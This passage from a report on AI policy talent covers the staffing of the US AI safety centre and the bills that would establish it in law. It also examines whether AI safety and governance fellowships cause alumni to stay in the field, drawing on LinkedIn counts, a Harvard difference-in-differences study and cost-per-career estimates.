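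It is hard to tell how many people from the 2023–2024 intake still work there. The Associated Press says only that the centre has "experienced departures". NIST (2026) named Andrew Kane as its chief of staff in March. NIST's *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026), a staff page for a research scientist who works on applied systems, dates from June, which suggests that the centre was still hiring scientists this year, though neither document gives a joining date. Neither the 2026 accounts of who runs the centre nor the reports of NIST's 2025 dismissals mention Christiano, so the public evidence doesn't show whether he was dismissed or resigned. Agencies have begun to recruit technologists again, but there is no sign yet of Talent Surge hires returning.

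### Bills to put the centre in law

A commerce secretary decided to create the centre, and a later one could close it. Two proposals in the House would establish it in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward each of them with a Democrat.

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which he and Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, would establish the centre in law for six years and authorise $10 million for 2027, the same as it gets now. NIST's director, or someone the director chooses, would run it. The centre would have no power to enforce anything or to demand data from companies, and no federal or state body could use what companies share with the centre to regulate them. The bill would also require the centre to follow scientific integrity policies and give staff and the public an anonymous way to report breaches. That clause is the part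 of the bill most relevant to the reports of White House control, though it predates them.

The other proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, Anna Lenhart's former employer, released in June. It would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The largest developers would have to write and carry out risk-management plans before releasing new models, and report serious safety incidents to the centre. In exchange, the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, which would probably affect California's SB 53. The sponsors described the draft as the start of a conversation, and the White House has been wary of strict requirements on companies.

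Both proposals would make the centre harder to abolish, but neither would have protected its staff in 2025. NIST has had its own statute for more than a century and still dismissed 73 probationary employees in one day. Lieu and Obernolte's bill would extend NIST's special power to hire technical experts from five years to seven. That would help the centre recruit more outsiders, but they would start on probation, as the previous recruits did.

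## How many fellows stay, and whether the fellowship is the reason

The only estimate of how many Talent Surge hires stayed in government came from a former recruiter. Fellowship programmes keep better records, partly to show donors and applicants where their alumni went. Horizon's latest call, in the copy from Binghamton University, says over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles, while TechCongress counts 35 regular congressional staff among its 130 fellows. A high figure can mean that a programme changes careers, or that it picks people who were heading into policy anyway (selection bias).

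### GovAI's alumni

GovAI runs a three-month fellowship in which people new to AI governance each complete a supervised research project. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI says about 60% of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety.

GovAI's test is stricter than Horizon's, which counts first jobs even if people held them only briefly. But GovAI counts jobs at Google DeepMind and Anthropic as influential roles, so the share in public service must be lower than 60%.

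The 60% also describes a smaller programme than the one GovAI runs now. GovAI took 36 fellows in 2024, 50% more than in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In the same report, GovAI puts the 2025 number at 74 in the director's note and 81 in the chapter on talent, without explaining the difference. The chapter also includes a 125% rise on 2024, which fits 81. GovAI planned for about 100 fellows in 2026. None of the 2025 fellows had been out for a year when GovAI wrote the report, so the 60% must come from fellows of 2024 and earlier, who competed with fewer newly trained people for jobs.

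Applications rose even faster, from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. GovAI accepted roughly one applicant in 28 in 2023 and one in 222 in 2025. Anyone accepted at that rate would probably be a strong candidate for other jobs in the field too, so the harder GovAI is to get into, the weaker a good career afterwards is as evidence that GovAI helped.

In GovAI's first full survey of its alumni, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. Respondents had to imagine what would have happened without the fellowship, and they may be inclined to think well of a programme that chose them.

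### Clay's 647 profiles

The closest thing to an outside count is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which is based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes.

| Fellowship | Main subject | Profiles | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Technical AI safety | 218 | 6.9% |
| GovAI | Governance | 118 | 10.2% |
| ERA | Both | 84 | 20.2% |
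| Pivotal | Both | 67 | 14.9% |
| Talos | European AI policy | 62 | 19.4% |
| Apart | Technical AI safety | 52 | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | Technical AI safety | 31 | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | Journalism | 21 | 0% |
| IAPS | AI policy | 12 | 0% |
| All nine | | 647 | 11.1% |

The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people appear under two programmes. Across all nine programmes, 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth went on to another afterwards, since employers are supposed to hire people straight from these programmes. A reader replied that students do several internships before graduating and nobody minds.

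Repeat fellowships also let several programmes claim the same career. Claire Dennis was an ERA fellow in 2023, then held a one-year research post at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. ERA presents her as a success, and GovAI could fairly do the same. Adding up every programme's successes would overstate how many people entered the field.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He called this a rough indication. He used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who counted, and he told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety. The sample includes people who were still in their fellowships, which would raise the figure. He estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI developers outside their safety teams.

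Clay's 80% is compatible with GovAI's 60% because his category is much wider. Fewer than a third of his profiles come from GovAI, Talos and IAPS, the three programmes devoted to policy, and Talos mainly serves Brussels. Clay counts a technical researcher who stays in a laboratory as having stayed, whereas GovAI would count the same person as having left.

The larger problem is that Clay could include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimated was a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that MATS claims 446 alumni, about twice as many as Clay had found. People who left the field have less reason to list a programme that their new employer has never heard of. Some senior people may also have removed it from their profiles, but the commenter thought it more likely that the missing alumni had left the field.

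This could change the answer substantially. If the alumni Clay didn't find stayed in the field at half the rate of those he found, the true figure would be 60% with half of all alumni found and about 53% with a third found. If none of the missing alumni stayed, it would be between 27% and 40%. That is surely too pessimistic, but the LinkedIn data can't rule it out.

### Fellows and finalists in the Harvard study

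Even a perfect count of who stayed could not show whether the fellowship was the reason. To study that question, Linos and colleagues at Harvard's People Lab traced both fellows and people who nearly became fellows.

The researchers used applicant records from four American programmes, none of them about AI. The Presidential Management Fellows programme put people with advanced degrees into federal agencies. Govern For America places graduates in state and local government, Foster America works in child welfare, and the Public Rights Project supplies lawyers to public offices. The records covered 17 cohorts and 2,141 people. The researchers matched these people to career histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles. The histories ran from ten years before the application to as many as nine years after it, and covered about 14 and a half years per person.

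The comparison group was the finalists, who reached the last stage of selection but whom the programme did not choose or could not place. They had wanted the same job and impressed the same selectors, so they are a much better comparison than the general public.

The groups could still differ from the start, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, 20% of future fellows and 15% of finalists work in government before applying, and 70% and 35% do afterwards. Fellows rose by 50 points and finalists by 20, so the estimated effect of the fellowship is 30 points. Comparing only the later shares would give 35, because it would include the 5-point lead fellows already had. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

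The real estimate, for holding a government job in the year right after the fellowship, was also 30 percentage points. The gap then shrank but stayed statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began, or six to seven years after a one- or two-year placement ended. The researchers found no evidence that fellows were more likely to have a job of some kind or to be in graduate school. The programmes seem to have moved people between sectors. Finalists were more likely than fellows to work in education or academia (by 12 points), professional services such as consulting (7 points) and other private companies (6 points).

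Linos and colleagues published the full paper in *Public Administration Review* in July 2025. They could not identify the mechanism, but Elizabeth Linos suggested some possible explanations in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School: applicants fill in one form where ordinary federal hiring might require dozens, they join a group of peers, and they gain some prestige.

The 30-point estimate is probably somewhat too high. In the Presidential Management Fellows programme, "finalists" were people who had passed selection but still had to find a federal agency willing to take them. The programme named 417 finalists from more than 6,300 applicants in one year, according to Brown University's Watson Institute. Finalists who never became fellows therefore included people no agency wanted and people who took a better offer elsewhere. Difference-in-differences can't remove this bias, because a finalist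 who accepts a consulting job in the spring changes course just as the two groups separate. Some of the gap would come from choices that finalists and agencies made during the search.

### Subtracting the finalists

The same reasoning applies to an AI programme's headline figure. Suppose that 90 of a fellowship's 100 alumni work in policy, and that 60 of 100 comparable finalists would too. Then 60 of the 90 alumni would have worked in policy without the fellowship, and it accounts for the other 30.

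Whether the fellowship is the reason fellows stay depends on what happened to the finalists who weren't selected, so a 90% retention rate alone is weak evidence. Open Philanthropy spent about $191,000 per fellow on Horizon's first cohort, and at that rate 100 fellows would cost about $19 million. The cost of each additional policy career would vary widely depending on how many of those fellows would have worked in policy anyway.

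| Alumni in policy, of 100 | Comparable finalists in policy, of 100 | Careers due to the programme | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 60 | about $320,000 |
| 90 | 60 | 30 | about $640,000 |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | about $3.8 million |

The Harvard study found that 57% of finalists worked in government at some point in the years after the fellowship period. Using that figure for Horizon's finalists would put them 33 points below Horizon's 90%. This is close to the study's 30 only by coincidence, so it doesn't confirm the study's result.

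The 57% includes anyone who worked in government at any point over a period of up to nine years. If five finalists each spend a different year in government, all five are included, even though only one is there in any given year. The share can therefore only rise with time, whereas Horizon's figure describes the job a fellow moved into after the programme. Horizon also includes think tanks, which the study does not. And the 57% comes from people who applied to work in child welfare, law and general administration. A usable comparison would measure the same outcome, over the same years, for an AI programme's own finalists and its alumni.

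### Why AI fellowships may differ

The fellows in the Harvard study worked in government during their fellowships, and some agencies could hire them directly at the end. GovAI fellows spend three months doing research outside government, and most of Horizon's first cohort began at think tanks. An effect that depends on already working in government would be weaker for them.

AI finalists also have unusual alternatives. A technology company may offer them several times a government salary, which would pull those who are turned down out of policy and make the fellowship's effect larger. But a finalist whom Horizon turns down can apply to TechCongress, GovAI or half a dozen newer schemes, and about a fifth of Clay's fellows had done more than one programme. Any single fellowship may therefore have a small effect even if all of them together have a large one.

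Technologists have also stayed in government less often than the Harvard results might suggest. Sarah Schacht traced 438 fellows from three earlier technology programmes, Code for America, Fuse Corps and the Presidential Innovation Fellows. Two jobs after the fellowship, 76 (17%) were still in government, according to FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. About 20% became government vendors within two years. The 17% may be a little low because some alumni could not be found online. Schacht also had no comparison group. She suggested that fellows left because the programmes had advertised themselves as short tours of duty, and because those who wanted to stay began looking for a job too late. Horizon recruits people who already want a career in public service, so its fellows should be more likely to stay.

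Since the years the Harvard study covers, the Trump administration has dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows programme, one of the four the study examined. Earlier cohorts may have stayed in government for years partly because their jobs were secure, and fellows who finished in 2025 could not count on that security.

No AI fellowship seems to have made this comparison itself. Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) audited 17 AI safety programmes, including Horizon, ERA and Talos but not GovAI, and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. At MATS, one of the more open programmes, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this keen were the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

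She proposes using the scores that programmes already hold. Selectors can't reliably tell the last person they accept from the first they reject, so a programme could compare people just above and just below the cutoff 18 months later, mostly from public profiles. Her main worry is that cohorts are small and programmes would have to pool their data. Whether they need to depends on the size of the effect. By the usual statistical conventions, about 32 fellows and 32 finalists are enough to detect a difference between 90% and 60%, but telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 of each. Horizon has more than 100 alumni and could probably test for a large effect now, at least if it compared all its finalists and not only those near the cutoff.

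Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that his programme mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, and that its best results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also opposed choosing fellows at random, because the mentors are volunteers who want the strongest applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that her design would not change how fellows are chosen and that the time to a first job is easy to measure.

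Another commenter, who had worked with the training programme ML4Good, raised what seems the better objection: a programme may exist mainly for its best three participants out of 15, and a comparison of applicants near the admission cutoff would leave them out. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, so the comparison would be useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but less useful for deciding whether to run the programme at all.

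### Jobs that someone else would have taken

Thomas-Walters also asks whether the employer would have found someone equally good without the fellowship, which can't be determined by comparing fellows with finalists. If a think tank had two excellent candidates and hired the one with a fellowship, the fellowship may have changed only who got the job. She found no programme that had published anything on this.

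The hiring evidence is mixed on whether fellows fill jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with job-seekers and employers, mentions one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post and a hiring manager who routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance. But employers left posts empty for months, and some preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. A year-long fellowship reduces that risk, so it may fill a job that would otherwise have stayed open.

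Think tanks can probably replace a fellow more easily than congressional offices can. A think tank that advertises an AI policy job now has plenty of trained applicants, while a congressional office that loses its fellow may well have no technologist at all.

### Staying and influence

Every job has equal weight in the counts of who stayed. The Harvard study counts any post in federal, state or local government as a success, whether the holder processes permits or advises the president. In GovAI's 60% figure, a junior analyst likewise counts the same as an adviser to a minister.

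Retention rates can also miss influence that people have already had. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the UK institute's creators, was working on international policy at Anthropic by late 2025, according to a GovAI event's speaker list. He would be a loss in a count of people in government and a success in a count like GovAI's, which includes industry. Neither count would reflect his work on the institute, or the help that Avi Gupta says he gave with Biden's order. But a fellow who spends ten years at a think tank writing reports that no official uses would raise a programme's retention rate.

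None of these counts records when a fellow first reached a shaping role, so nobody can yet compare how long fellows and finalists took to get there. If GovAI's alumni are right that the fellowship saved them a year, a count taken five years later might show as many finalists as fellows in the field, and the programme would appear to have had no effect. That would fit the shrinking gap in the Harvard study, if the gap shrank because finalists were catching up and not because fellows were leaving. A year could still matter a lot in this period. Someone who reached government in early 2023 could work on Biden's executive order or help set up either institute, but by early 2024 the founding decisions on all three had been made.
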